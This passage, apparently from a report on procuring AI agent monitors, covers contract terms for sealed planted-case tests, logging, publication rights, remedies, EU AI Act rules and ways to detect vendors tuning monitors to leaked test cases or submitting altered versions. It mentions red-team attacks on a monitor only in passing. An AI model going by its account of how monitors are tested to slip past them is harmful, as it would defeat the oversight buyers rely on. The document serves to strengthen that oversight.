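Buyers can most easily insist on these requirements before they sign. The contract should require the vendor to announce every change to the monitor in advance, separately from other product news, and to let the buyer keep the old version until the new one passes the acceptance test. If the monitor runs on the vendor's servers, the buyer can't hold back an update on its own.

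For a sealed test, the buyer and vendor can appoint a third party, such as a testing laboratory, to write planted cases, run them and report only the totals. Keeping the cases secret is harder when the monitor runs in the vendor's cloud, because every case passes through the vendor's servers. The contract can forbid the vendor from keeping test traffic or training on it, and the laboratory can mix the cases with ordinary calls so that they are hard to recognize. The laboratory should also hold some cases back for later tests.

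**Logs.** The customer needs a record of every call, including those the monitor allowed or did not check, with any verdict, the reason for it and the policy version. Codex stores transcripts of its Auto-review sessions on the user's computer by default, so a company has to collect them from each developer's machine. These records can contain passwords and customer data. Uber limits the risk by sampling, redacting and eventually deleting the content.

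**Publication.** The customer should be free to publish its results, along with the version and settings it tested. The vendor can reasonably ask for a few weeks to check the results and fix any weakness that attackers could exploit, but it should not be able to veto publication, since customers would then see mostly favourable results.

Recent agreements between AI laboratories and outside evaluators are a useful comparison. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish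 independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

OpenAI's terms cover more organizations, while Anthropic's terms for METR appear to leave less room for delay. The right to redact may matter more than either difference. In a November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A buyer should therefore specify what the vendor may redact. Error rates, sample sizes and settings should never count as confidential, although the text of a working attack might.

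**Remedies.** If a retest shows that the monitor exceeds an agreed limit, the vendor should have a fixed time to correct it. If the vendor doesn't, the customer should be able to end the contract without penalty or get money back. Tying these remedies to a test is more practical than tying them to an incident, because the two sides may never agree on whether the monitor should have prevented a particular loss.

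The limits have to cover false alarms and misses at the same setting. A vendor that pays only for false alarms can avoid paying by making the monitor less sensitive, and one that pays only for misses can avoid paying by blocking more actions, whether or not they are harmful. In practice, limiting false alarms also helps prevent misses, because people stop using a monitor that interrupts them too often. OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall in its code review agent to keep false alarms down, arguing that users bypass a system that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome".

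### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act has a rule similar to the reporting sheet. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must declare their systems' accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. The systems must also perform consistently throughout their lifetime and resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate them.

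The rule doesn't apply yet. On 24 July 2026, the EU published a law amending the Act (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, 2026). Under the amended timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 15 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and critical infrastructure. It takes effect on 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk under Annex I, which concerns certain regulated products.

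Many agent monitors may fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Commission, for example, places an AI system that monitors an energy network for cyberattacks outside the high-risk class.

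A monitor that does more than cybersecurity, such as one that stops an agent from opening the wrong valve at a water plant, might fall within the class. The Commission's draft guidelines, as summarized in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, include systems that supervise another system performing a safety function. But under the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A vendor might therefore stay outside the class by selling the same monitor purely as a cybersecurity product.

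When an agent is itself high-risk, for example because it screens job applicants, its provider will have to declare the agent's accuracy. That declaration could cover only how well the agent ranks applicants and leave out how often its monitor misses a dangerous call.

Article 15 also doesn't specify which metrics to use. A provider could declare plain accuracy, which is a poor guide when dangerous calls are rare. The Commission must encourage better benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually make the declarations more useful. A company buying a monitor in 2026 has to get the figures it needs by contract.

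### Who else could set a standard

NIST is the obvious candidate in the United States. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked for public comment in early 2026 on how to secure AI agents. NIST could settle definitions, such as whether vendors should divide the number of false alarms by the number of reviewed calls or by the number of all calls. Its standards are voluntary, so they would have the most effect if large customers or government departments required them.

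Buyers can also look for certification, such as AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025. It combines an audit of a company's controls with technical tests. A certificate can save a small buyer from checking those controls itself. But a buyer can't tell a monitor's miss rate from a pass, so it should ask for the test results and check that they cover the version on sale.

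Antivirus testing is the closest precedent. Vendors and testing laboratories founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008, after years of arguments over whether tests were fair. AMTSO sets rules for how laboratories conduct tests but does not run tests itself. Under its standard, laboratories publish their test plans and let vendors comment on the results.

A similar body for agent monitors could adopt the reporting sheet and require every laboratory to test at a stated false positive rate. Vendors would probably be among its members, as they are at AMTSO, and they might resist tests that make their products look bad. Buyers would need enough votes to overrule them.

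### Cost, leaked tests and tuning to the test

The strongest practical objection is that all this takes more staff time than a small company can spare. Reading 15 alarms at five minutes each takes just over an hour. Writing the planted cases takes far longer. If each case and its twin take an hour to write and check, 76 pairs take about two working weeks, and 29 pairs take most of one week.

A company with ten employees may reasonably do less. It could ask for the reporting sheet, run the monitor in shadow mode for a few weeks and plant 29 cases of the one action it fears most. Several small customers could share the cost of a laboratory's test, which is one reason the right to publish matters. Each would still have to run the monitor on its own traffic, because false alarms depend heavily on the kind of work.

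Each time a laboratory uses a set of test cases, the vendor also gets another chance to learn them, so the fixed set for checking every release will gradually measure misses less reliably. The laboratory can detect this by writing a large batch of cases at once and randomly holding half of them back. If a monitor later misses two of 76 cases in the used half and 12 of 76 in the reserved half, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the vendor has probably tuned its product to the used cases.

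Tuning can also make the monitor better in general, as Anthropic's changes after Apollo Research's first attacks may have done, and the monitor will then do better on the reserved cases too. The worst outcome is that a vendor submits a different product from the one it sells. In 2015, the antivirus laboratories AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin withdrew that year's certifications from the Chinese company Qihoo 360. They had found that the versions it submitted for testing used another company's detection engine by default, while most of its customers' versions had that engine switched off.

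A buyer can guard against this by having the laboratory test through an ordinary customer account, without telling the vendor which account it is. The buyer can also compare the version and settings in the laboratory's report with those in its own logs.
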